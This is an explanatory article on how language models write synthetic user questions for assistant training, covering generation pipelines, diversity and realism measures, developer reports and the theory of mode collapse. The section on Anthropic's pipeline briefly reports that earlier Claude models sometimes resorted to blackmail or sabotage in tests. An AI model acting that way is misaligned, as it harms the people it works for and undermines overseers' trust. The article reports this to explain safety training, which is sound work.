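# User questions written by frontier models as training data: realism, repetition and homogenisation

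## What generated user questions are and how they are made

A generated user question is a message that a language model writes in the role of a person using a chat assistant. Developers use these questions to train and test assistants. An assistant learns how to answer from many thousands of worked examples, each of which must begin with a user's message.

A training example pairs a user's message with the answer that the developer would like the assistant to give. The field calls the message a question, a prompt or an instruction, even when it is a complaint. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) defines training instructions as question-and-answer pairs, of one turn or several, that show how a model and its users should interact. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model (the student) to make it more likely to produce the answer after the question. In *Human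 or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) write the quantity to minimise as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to answer y given question x.

In that formula, the student is trained to answer x but not to write it, so flawed questions and flawed answers have different effects. A bad answer directly teaches the student to respond badly. If the answer is excellent but the question is unlikely, the student learns to respond well to something users rarely ask, while some more common question is left out of its training.

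Either a person or a model can write the question, and either can write the answer. For example, a librarian might write both, a model might answer a question that a visitor sent to the enquiry desk, a librarian might answer a question that a model made up, or a model might write both. Labelling a dataset "synthetic" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows whether the label refers to the questions, the answers or both.

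### Why developers generate questions

Suppose a public library wants an assistant for its website. It has 200 service records, short entries on topics such as opening hours, renewals, printing and home delivery. It asks a strong language model (the generator) to write five questions about each record, for a total of 1,000.

One reason for the library to generate questions is that nobody has used its assistant yet. Developers who have documents but no log of real questions usually pick a document at random and have a model write a question and an answer from it, according to *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin et al., 2025). Waiting for a log would not solve everything, because patrons' messages contain names, card numbers and unpaid fines. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati et al., 2026) lists sensitivity, danger, scarcity and expense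 among the reasons for making data instead of collecting it.

Logs also cover topics unevenly. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) searched politically relevant prompts from public chat logs for six topics and found 324 about the adoption of AI but only four about the recent conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, because the logs predate it. A developer who wants fifty questions on every topic cannot get them from such logs. Husain and Shankar (2025), writing about test questions in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend generating them when an application does not yet have enough traffic, and for known failures that rarely appear in real use. They add that generated questions cannot show how common a failure is, since the developer decides how many of each kind to generate.

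Synthetic examples are also much cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-made example costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and that a synthetic one costs one or two cents. At their rates for general helpfulness data, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. Each example is a conversation with two candidate answers and a verdict on which is better, so the figures don't show the cost of the question alone. Still, the price difference explains why a developer with a small budget would hardly consider anything but synthetic data.

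### The pipeline

The common method is called "generate then filter", and its first step is to choose the source material. For the library, this is the 200 records. The choice limits which questions are likely to appear. If no record mentions dogs, the generator is unlikely to produce a question about whether a patron may bring one. Many developers also plan at this point how the questions will vary. A program randomly picks a type of patron (a student, a parent, someone without a card), a level of difficulty and a tone, and adds these to the prompt. Greco and colleagues prefer these random draws to a prompt that merely tells a model to "be diverse", because a draw takes few resources and its proportions are known in advance. Husain and Shankar also warn that an unstructured request for test queries produces generic and repetitive ones. They suggest writing twenty combinations of attributes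 by hand, having a model extend the list, and turning each combination into a question in a separate prompt.

The next step is to write the prompt, which contains the record, the chosen attributes and some instructions. Filice and colleagues tell their generator to assume that the user has no access to the document, and never to refer to it. Without such an instruction, the questions might well begin "According to the record", which no library patron would type.

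The developer then filters the questions. A program can reject malformed output, and a second model can judge whether the record answers the question. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which builds questions from German statutes, describes its reviewing model as "strictly subtractive", meaning that it discards candidates and cannot add a new type of question. A filter can therefore remove bad questions without filling any gap in the set. It can also create new gaps. If the library keeps only the questions its records can answer, it discards requests for services it does not offer, which real patrons presumably make often. For this reason, Greco and colleagues advise checking the mix of questions again after filtering. In one of their own runs, on database queries, about 68% of 300,000 candidates failed the checks, and a cut that large could easily shift the mix away from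 the planned one.

Removing duplicates differs from other filters because it compares each question with the others in the set. For example, "What time do you close on Saturday?" could be generated for both the opening-hours record and the study-rooms record. *STELLAR-E* (2026) computes how far apart the items in a set are in meaning and keeps only those that pass a minimum distance.

A model then writes the answers, usually with access to the record, and the developer trains the student on the finished pairs. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, feed each generated question into a second prompt that produces the answer, whereas Filice and colleagues ask for the question and answer together and filter the pair. Filtering pairs can remove a good question because its answer was poor, so faults in the answers can affect which questions remain.

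### Four ways to ask the generator

The library can make its request in several ways, which differ in what they put in the generator's context (the text available to it while it writes).

A pipeline that needs five questions for each of 200 records can make 1,000 separate calls, each with one record and an otherwise empty context. The fifth call for a record about printing may then return the same question as the first, because its context doesn't include the earlier questions. The pipeline can instead request all five questions in one reply, which takes 200 calls. The generator can then make the five differ from one another, but its context still doesn't include the questions it wrote for the other 199 records.

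A third possibility is a running conversation, in which the library pastes in the first record, receives five questions, pastes in the second record, and continues in the same context to the end. By the last record, the context holds 995 earlier questions, unless the library has trimmed it. The model might avoid repeating those questions or might copy their pattern, and it would take an experiment to tell which effect is stronger.

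Finally, the library can use a simulated user, where one model plays the patron and writes each new message in response to an assistant's last reply. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the simulating model a task summarised from a real conversation, such as writing a résumé for a job as an accounts assistant, and have it work on that task with a chatbot. Banerjee and colleagues build helpfulness conversations of one to three turns, starting each from a randomly drawn description of a person.

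Real systems mix these arrangements. Filice and colleagues use a new prompt for each question they need, but request three candidates each time so that a filter can choose among them and keep at most one.

People use "multi-turn generation" to mean two unrelated things, either that the developer holds a long conversation with the generator or that the finished product is a dialogue. The library's running conversation takes 200 turns and yields 1,000 one-line questions, none of which belongs to a dialogue. If a simulated patron is instead started afresh 1,000 times, the result is 1,000 dialogues, each generated without any of the others in context. A finding that long conversations with the generator increase repetition is therefore not evidence about whether generating dialogues does.

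### Realism, diversity and coverage

Realism is how closely a set of generated questions matches the distribution of real users' questions. It is a property of the whole set, since each question may look plausible even when the topics are wrong or appear in the wrong proportions. Liu and colleagues' main criticism of existing tests of simulated users is that they tend to show a judge one dialogue at a time, and so may miss patterns that appear only across many. Diversity is how much the questions in a set differ from one another in wording, form or meaning. Coverage is the share of real users' needs that appear in the set at all.

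Papers use these terms differently. Filice and colleagues use "fidelity" for the plausibility of a single question and define "diversity" as reaching all or many of the questions humans ask, which is closer to coverage as just defined. But their scores measure how much the questions differ from one another rather than coverage.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. The library's real patrons have twelve needs. Of every 100 messages they send, 60 concern opening hours, 30 concern renewals, and the other ten each concern a different rare need, such as a broken printer, a dog, or home delivery for a housebound parent. The last column of the table gives the distance between each generated set's mix of needs and the real one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

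| Invented set | Typical question | Diversity | Coverage | Distance from the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve specialist questions on twelve subjects no patron raises | "Which standard governs the map catalogue?" | High | 0 of 12 | 1.00 |
| A checklist with one question per need, all in the same wording | "Could you please provide detailed information about renewals?" | Low in wording | 12 of 12 | 0.73 |
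| Ten messages in the style of the enquiry desk: six on hours, three on renewals, one on the printer | "what time u close today" | Low in meaning | 3 of 12 | 0.09 |

The specialist set would score very well on any measure that rewards variety, but it is useless. The enquiry-desk set covers only three of the twelve needs, yet those three account for 91 of every 100 real messages. Its coverage is poor partly because ten questions cannot cover twelve needs. A realistic set of 1,000 questions would include each rare need about ten times, so a need missing from a large set is generally a sign that the set is also unrealistic.

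A developer may have good reason to use a less realistic set. The library may sensibly give the housebound parent more than one question in a hundred, since an assistant hardly needs 600 questions about opening hours. But the developer needs some idea of the real distribution to depart from it knowingly.

### How researchers measure these properties

The oldest scores count repeated words. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) divides the number of distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in a model's output by the total number of words. The questions "when do you open" and "when do you close" have eight words in total, five of them distinct, so the score for single words, distinct-1, is 5/8, or 0.63. They have four distinct pairs of neighbouring words, so distinct-2 is 4/8, or 0.5. A later variant, n-gram diversity,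 divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number of all n-grams of that length and adds up the ratios for lengths one to four.

Self-BLEU measures how similar the sentences in a collection are to each other. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, calculated it by scoring each sentence against all the others in the collection and averaging the results. A higher average means less diversity. For example, having both "How do I renew a book" and "how do I renew a DVD" in a collection raises the score because they share most of their words, and replacing one of them with "printer jammed again" would lower it.

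These scores have known weaknesses. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) found that scores based on ratios of distinct words closely track text length, because longer texts have more chances to repeat words. They argue that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Self-BLEU depends less on length but is slow to compute. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores like it would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. As a quick substitute for the word-counting scores, they suggest the compression ratio, which measures how much the whole set shrinks in an ordinary file compressor. Repetitive text shrinks more. Filice and colleagues report that technical terms count as variety because they are rare, and that a set written only for simulated experts scored higher than one written only for simulated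 laypeople on every diversity measure they used. A generator that uses a lot of jargon would therefore look more diverse than the public it imitates.

Word counts also miss paraphrases, such as "Can I bring my dog?" and "Are pets allowed inside?", which have no words in common. To catch such pairs, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compute the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the library sets its threshold at 0.85 and the two questions about animals score 0.88, they count as near-duplicates and the library removes one. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, because a low one would treat questions about renewing by phone and renewing online as duplicates even though they need different answers, while a high one would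 keep both questions about animals.

Another measure of diversity is the average distance between questions in a set. *RealityTest* (2026), which collected ways of asking a chatbot whether it is an AI, reports an average distance of 0.85 for human-written questions and 0.53 for machine-written ones.

None of the scores so far refers to real users unless somebody computes them for a real set as well, and even then two sets can be equally varied and have no subject in common. For realism one needs a comparison of distributions. The researcher sorts both sets into categories, such as topics or intents, and compares the shares. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

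TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If 60% of real questions are about hours and 40% about renewals, while the generated set has 30% and 70%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the generated questions would have to change category for the mixes to match. Liu and colleagues use this measure for users' intents, feedback, emotions and disclosures about themselves.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

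JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1, but it penalises categories missing from one side more heavily. The example above gives 0.07. Suppose instead that 70% of real questions concern hours and 30% renewals, while the generated set has 70% on hours, 30% on cataloguing rules and none on renewals. Total variation is still 0.3, but Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to 0.3. Some papers report its square root, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale. Both measures also depend on the categories the researcher picked. If the only category were "questions about the library", every set in the table above would score as perfectly realistic.

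The last measure is a blind test in which human judges see real and generated material without labels and say which is which. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four annotators pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked them to pick the real one. They picked the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. If judges see one item at a time, they also need to see real items for comparison. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that annotators took its simulated users for human 72% of the time and real users for human 75% of the time. Each group had sixteen transcripts, so the three-point gap means very little.

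Passing such a test can also show less than it seems to. Chalkidis asked three people to rank prompts by how likely a real person would be to type them, with ties allowed. Real prompts had a mean rank of 1.25, prompts written by a Claude model 1.26, and prompts made by filling slots in templates 1.53. The annotators agreed only weakly, so part of the near-tie may reflect how hard the task is. More importantly, the three prompts in each comparison shared a topic, an intent and a political stance. This is a fair way to test wording, but it removes any difference in what people ask about and how often. If a good mimic rewrote the library's checklist, all twelve questions could pass the same test while their mix remained 0.73 away from the mix of questions patrons ask.

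## What developers report about their own question generators

Nearly everything public about how developers generate questions comes from the developers themselves, in the technical reports that accompany new models and in occasional posts about training. Like medical case reports, these accounts can show that a fault occurs in practice and how one team dealt with it, but not how common it is, because developers describe the faults they happened to notice and seldom count them. The accounts also rarely show whether the fault harmed the student model.

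### Early recipes

The first widely copied method was Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues published in 2022. They started with 175 human-written tasks. A program repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks from this pool and had it continue the list. The program discarded any new task worded too much like an existing one and added the rest to the pool, so later prompts included some tasks GPT-3 had written. In 2023 the Alpaca project applied the method to a newer model, GPT-3.5, and released about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs.

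UltraChat, from the same year, extended the idea to whole conversations with a simulated user. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, count almost 1.5 million UltraChat conversations, in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. Persona Hub (2024) was meant to make the questions more varied. Its developers used web text to create about a billion short descriptions of people, so that each prompt could include a different one. They hoped a generator would write something different for a nurse than for a lorry driver.

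In all these methods, the developer tells the generator what to write. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu and colleagues give it no such instructions. Chat models read a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Normally the model receives the marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message and the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it continues the text with an answer. With Magpie, the developer sends only the first marker. The most likely continuation is a user's message, so the model writes one. A program then sends this message back in the usual form and collects the answer. Since the model picks its words partly at random, repeating the procedure yields new questions.

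Nobody chooses the topics in Magpie, so the mix of questions is whatever the model tends to produce. In two of Xu and colleagues' sets, this mix included few reasoning questions, to which they attribute weak results on reasoning tasks. They added a supplementary set to compensate. Ma and colleagues describe the method as extracting questions from the model. These are not necessarily the questions that users ask, and in Ma and colleagues' own training runs, questions written by people mostly worked better.

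### Anthropic's pipeline and its faults

The most detailed recent account comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The researchers made these conversations because earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in tests, and they wanted training examples that didn't simply copy those tests.

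Claude starts with a short description of the unwanted behaviour and with Anthropic's constitution, a document on how the model should behave. It uses these to list relevant principles, then lists types of prompt for each principle. Kutasov and colleagues left this second step very open so that Claude would produce a wide range of types. Claude then invents a scenario for each combination of principle and type, such as a user who has to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It next writes the user's message and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation with its assistant). Finally, Claude drafts an answer, reads the scenario, prompt and answer together, and rewrites the prompt.

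Kutasov and colleagues publish the guidance they gave Claude for improving the prompts, much of which criticises earlier output. Many user messages did not sound human. They opened with "Hi there", or the user gave their name. They were long and well organised, whereas people who have a lot to say are more likely to dump it in no particular order. They also gave a lot of background, whereas people often just ask. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and some made false claims about what Claude could do.

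The false claims also damaged the answers. If a system prompt says that Claude can look something up but no such tool exists, the model usually points this out in its answer instead of dealing with the dilemma. A student trained on many such examples might well learn to dispute its instructions. Kutasov and colleagues therefore told Claude to use the draft answer to check the question. If the model refuses to take part, the scenario is generally too far-fetched, as when the system prompt says that the model is the president of the United States. Claude should then make the scenario more believable or openly ask for role play.

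Some of the other faults probably come from the purpose of the messages. Under the same guidance, good messages put the model in a difficult position and contain enough information for a meaningful response. A dilemma is hard to describe in one careless line, so such messages will tend to be longer and better explained than most of what people type.

Kutasov and colleagues print one full conversation, chosen at random, and it illustrates the problem. The user runs cybersecurity for a regional power grid and asks how far automated defences should go without human approval. The system prompt begins "As an AI assistant with expertise in cybersecurity" rather than "You are", and the user's message opens casually, with no greeting or name. But the message runs to about 220 words in four tidy paragraphs, covering the current rule, the 2019 accident that led to it, last week's attack and the board's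 fears before ending on a precise question. A single example is weak evidence about a whole set, but here the rewriting seems to have removed faults that are easy to name, such as greetings, and left those that are a matter of degree, such as length and tidiness.

It is also unclear how much the faults mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped rewriting the prompts, the trained model's behaviour changed by less than the margin of error. But they measured misconduct in dilemmas, and a model could do well on that while handling short, messy, everyday messages badly.

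Anthropic uses what Kutasov and colleagues call a "fanout structure" to get variety across a whole dataset. They illustrate it with imitation web documents about the constitution, and say the method adapts easily to conversations. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and writes several documents for each. A fresh copy of the model edits each document, and a final scoring step removes those that conflict with the constitution.

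The library could break down its enquiries in the same way, from renewals to renewals by phone and then to individual questions. This would stop one subject from dominating the set. But with ten questions on each kind of enquiry, the set would be a longer version of the earlier checklist, with as many questions about dogs as about opening hours. Any need the generator missed at the first step would get no questions.

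Kutasov and colleagues have Claude write the documents for each subtype in a single context, which they say gives "a higher chance of diversity". They don't report a comparison with separate calls or say whether Claude writes the documents in one reply or over several turns. Each context covers only one subtype, so documents of different subtypes may still repeat one another.

The document prompt also forbids seven names, probably because of repetition between contexts: Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. Somebody at Anthropic had evidently seen these names in many documents. No single document would have revealed the problem, since Sarah Chen is a plausible name. The ban doesn't stop the model from overusing certain names, so others may replace these seven. It also increases variety but makes the documents somewhat less realistic, because any large sample of real American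 web pages would mention many people named Smith.

### Disclosed mixes of real and generated questions

Kutasov and colleagues do not say what share of Claude's training questions are generated. Such figures come from developers who publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the fullest accounts, lists the sources of the prompts that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Olmo 3 models. Many of the real prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and GPT models. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) describe a much simpler research mix with three sources. They generated new answers for it but no new questions.

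| Training mix | Examples | Questions from WildChat users | Questions generated from personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Instruct model | 2,152,112 | 302,406 (14%) | 254,936 (12%) |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think model | 2,268,468 | 83,054 (4%) | 223,123 (10%) |
| Feuer and Hegde | 366,550 | 246,750 (67%) | 20,000 (5%) |

The Instruct model has more than three times as many WildChat questions as the Think model, perhaps because it is meant for everyday chat, while the Think model's training concentrates on long reasoning. Most of the remaining examples in the table's three mixes are mathematics, code, puzzles, safety prompts and exam questions. To count the generated questions, a reader would have to trace every source to its origin, and some sources are hard to classify. For example, 136,833 of the Instruct model's prompts are existing prompts to which the developers added requirements that a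 program can check. The counts can also overstate the number of distinct questions. The Think model's largest source has about 753,000 mathematics examples but only about 47,000 distinct questions, because it repeats each problem sixteen times with different solutions.

The Olmo team did not aim to make its prompts as close as possible to real questions. For preference training, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the team decided early on to limit real questions from WildChat to 35% of the prompts. A footnote explains: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." WildChat made up less than 12% of the final preference mix.

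The developers also sorted their data by topic and removed or thinned out topics they considered irrelevant, such as image requests and an excess of basic greetings in WildChat. They report that this improved the model's behaviour in informal tests. This seems a sensible use of a training budget, but users will presumably still send the model greetings and image requests.

The greetings seem to conflict with Anthropic's guidance, which treats "Hi there" as a sign of a machine-written message. Both teams could be right, because people may often send "hi" alone but seldom put a greeting before a long, detailed request. If so, a rule that removes all greetings would make the long requests more realistic but would also remove realistic short messages. Neither report includes the counts needed to check this.

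Nvidia's use of generated questions to train its Nemotron models varies with the skill it wants to teach. For general chat, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes taking real users' prompts from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, generating new answers, and having the same model play the user to continue the conversation. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the simulated user follows strategies written by people, such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new situation. The change suggests that the simulated user had been monotonous without this direction, although Nvidia publishes no measurements of this. In both cases, the first message may be the only part of the conversation that a real person wrote.

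Another drawback of reusing real questions is that they become dated. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia largely kept the Ultra recipe for its newest chat data and refreshed the answers with more recent models. The questions stay the same even as the answers improve with each release. Ma and colleagues date the LMSYS answers to mid-2023, so some of the user messages used for Nano were more than two years old when the model was released.

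For more specialised skills, Nvidia generates most of the questions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations in 838 subject areas, up from 15,588 in five areas for Nano. For database queries, a program varies the style, register and politeness of each request, so that some are abbreviated and others formal. For finance, the developers started with 565 questions written by experts, substituted different companies and years, and had a model paraphrase the results. After filtering, they had 366,243 question-and-answer pairs, or about 650 for every original question. This set is unlikely to contain many more kinds of question than the experts thought of.

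The filters in *Nemotron 3 Super* also change the mix of requests. For its command-line coding assistant, Nvidia generated about 20,000 requests and then removed those that referred to existing code, because the assistant would be working in an empty folder and would waste effort looking for files. That left about 15,000 requests to build something from scratch, although programmers must often want help with code they already have. Nvidia noticed the gap and added roughly 3,000 tasks based on existing projects. For customer service, it ran each scenario sixteen times and dropped those in which the simulated agent always succeeded or always failed. This concentrates training on cases the student can learn from, but it also removes easy requests, which are probably common in real customer service.

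Sometimes the developers aren't aiming for realism. To train Super to search the web, they built questions from chains of four to eight linked facts, then had a model rewrite them to hide the intermediate steps. They called the results search riddles. For a finance assistant in Nemotron 3.5, they looked for gaps in coverage by comparing their questions with the categories of a public benchmark. Covering those categories covers users' needs only as far as the benchmark's designers knew what users ask.

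According to their open reports, Nvidia and the Allen Institute both took personas for their instruction-following questions from a large collection of invented people compiled by Meyer and Corneil. The two developers may therefore be generating questions for much the same invented people, even though their pipelines are separate.

### What developers leave out

The Nemotron reports show the overall data blend only as a chart of datasets by subject, so readers can't tell how many of the "chat" messages came from people. Ma and colleagues observed in 2025 that most developers who release a model's weights still keep its instruction-tuning data closed. Developers of closed models generally don't publish this data either, and they don't report the proportion of real to generated questions, the number of candidates their filters reject, or the mix of subjects before and after filtering.

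*Teaching Claude Why* is unusually frank about faults, but it has the same gaps. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many messages opened with a greeting before or after the rewriting. They also do not compare the generated messages with a sample from Claude's actual users, so their statements about what people normally write rest on their judgement.

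## Why a model's questions can differ from users' questions in theory

A developer with no sample of real messages can still work out how a generated set might go wrong by describing real and generated questions with the same kind of formula and subtracting one from the other. This is ordinary algebra, so it holds for any generator, but the developer needs data to find out how large the errors are.

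### Weights, phrasing and missing questions

Take the library with its 200 records. Let wᵣ be the share of patrons' questions that record r answers, and let fᵣ(x) be the probability that a patron with such a question types exactly the message x. Some questions, such as whether the library repairs laptops, have no record. Call their total share w₀ and their distribution f₀(x). The probability that the next message is x is then

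P(x) = Σ wᵣ fᵣ(x) + w₀ f₀(x)

The generator gives record r a share vᵣ and phrases its questions according to gᵣ(x). If it works only from records, its formula has no final term:

Q(x) = Σ vᵣ gᵣ(x)

Subtracting and rearranging gives

P(x) − Q(x) = Σ (wᵣ − vᵣ) fᵣ(x) + Σ vᵣ [fᵣ(x) − gᵣ(x)] + w₀ f₀(x)

The first sum is the effect of wrong weights, where the generator writes too many questions about some records and too few about others. The middle sum is the effect of wrong phrasing. Phrasing here also covers which part of a record people ask about and how much background they give. The last term is missing mass, the share of real questions that the generator never writes.

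Suppose that 50% of patrons' questions are about ten popular records, 40% are about the other 190, and 10% fit no record. The library generates five questions per record.

| Questions about | Real share | Five per record | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten popular records | 50% | 5% | 55.6% |
| The other 190 records | 40% | 95% | 44.4% |
| Nothing in the records | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation distance from the real mix | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

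The distance for even generation is ½(0.45 + 0.55 + 0.10) = 0.55. In training, the library can count each question about a popular record ten times and each of the others about 0.42 times. The distance then falls to 0.10, which equals the missing share. No choice of weights can reduce it further, because the set contains no questions of the missing kind. The library would have to get them from somewhere other than its records, such as its staff. It could also ask the generator to invent questions that no record answers, but those would be the model's guesses about what patrons want.

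To reweight the questions, the library needs to know the real shares, and if it had a log that showed them, it might not need to generate questions at all. Reweighting also makes the set less informative, because 50 questions now carry more than half the weight. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 1,000 weighted questions are about as informative as 157 unweighted ones.

These figures don't account for differences in wording. Suppose that 80% of patrons' messages on every subject are short fragments and the rest are full sentences, while only 10% of the generator's are fragments. Even with perfect weights and nothing missing, the distance would be 0.7. Combined with the error from writing five questions per record, it would be about 0.78, which is less than the sum of the two errors because they partly affect the same questions.

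### Why separate calls repeat themselves

Instead of reweighting, the library could generate more questions, about 56 for each of the ten popular records. It would then need a generator that can write 56 different questions about opening hours.

How often a generator repeats itself depends on its distribution. Suppose it can write 1,000 types of question, and type i has probability pᵢ each time. If the calls are independent, the chance that n calls all miss type i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of distinct types:

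E[distinct] = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If a model is equally likely to produce each of 1,000 question types, 1,000 calls yield about 632 distinct types on average, and the other 368 questions repeat a type. If ten types share half the probability and the other 990 share the rest, the expected number of distinct types drops to about 403. Some repetition therefore doesn't show a fault in the model, and a developer has to compare the amount with what chance alone would produce.

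Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use a related quantity, the probability that two independent draws coincide:

C = Σ pᵢ²

The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C, is the effective number of choices. It is 1,000 when all the types are equally likely, but only about 40 when ten types share half the probability. The number of distinct types falls much less steeply, from 632 to 403, because it depends mostly on the rare types, whereas the collision probability depends mostly on the common ones.

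Real questions are concentrated too. If the questions that fit no record are all different, and each group of records shares its questions evenly, patrons' questions have an effective number of about 39 records. A set with five questions per record has an effective number of 200. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should imitate. They call a ratio above 1 mode collapse and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion. The library's set has a ratio of about 0.19, so it is far too varied across records. It may also be too uniform within each record, if every question about renewals is the same polite sentence, and a single diversity score for the whole set could hide both faults.

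The formula for distinct types assumes independent draws from one distribution. Separate calls with the same prompt fit this assumption well. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) points out that a model that starts each call with an empty context has no way to avoid the likely outputs it has already produced. In a batch or a running conversation, each question can depend on earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies.

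### Why a tuned model's output is concentrated

The calculation shows how a peaked distribution affects a set of questions, but not why a generator would have one. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers to make an assistant. They then usually give it preference training, for which people or models choose the better of two answers.

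Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of variety to the people who choose. They cite psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and they propose that raters give typical answers extra credit. Leaving out a noise term that later cancels, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the request, y is the response, and r_true is how good the response really is. The base model's probability for the response, π_ref(y | x), stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias.

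Preference training seeks a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The model that does best on this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

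When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive bias makes γ larger than 1, which moves probability from rare responses to common ones. Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to ask about opening hours, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 3, the tuned model's probabilities are about 89%, 11% and 0.4%.

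The argument so far is theoretical, but whether raters have the bias is an empirical question. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, with both answers in each pair scored equally for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In a further test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. But GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four, so that dataset is weak evidence of human taste.

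The HelpSteer result supports a positive α, though not conclusively. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if typical answers also tend to be clearer, raters may be rewarding quality rather than typicality. A developer also can't get the size of the effect by putting the estimate straight into the formula for γ, because the researchers estimated 0.57 from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response.

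GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no bias in the raters. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they start from the same optimum and compare two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

The ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If β is 0.001 and one response scores just 0.01 higher than the other, the ratio becomes about 22,000 times what it was in the base model. If the rewards are equal, the ratio doesn't change, so a rare phrasing remains rare.

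Both arguments describe a model that training has brought to its optimum, but a real model may not be able to represent that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with toy models that choose each token from the previous one alone. With a weak penalty, training from eight random starting models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but the average distance from the intended distribution was 0.70, while another model of the same kind came within 0.36. Training can therefore make a model collapse further than the formula for the optimum implies.

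Timing is a more serious problem for the rater explanation. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and later stages made them only modestly more similar. The researchers then tested base models on metaphors. When they began the text with "Sure! Happy to help.", a Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, and an Olmo base model compared it to a thief in 85%. A plainer opening produced more varied metaphors.

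Fortier and colleagues conclude that the base model learns these preferences and that later training brings them out. They also fine-tuned a Llama base model on data that included one food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, but the model did not learn them. It learned the time metaphor only after the data repeated it five to seven times. These tests cover five topics and one 8-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about library questions. They suggest that a few unusual questions in a large training set might not change what a generator tends to write.

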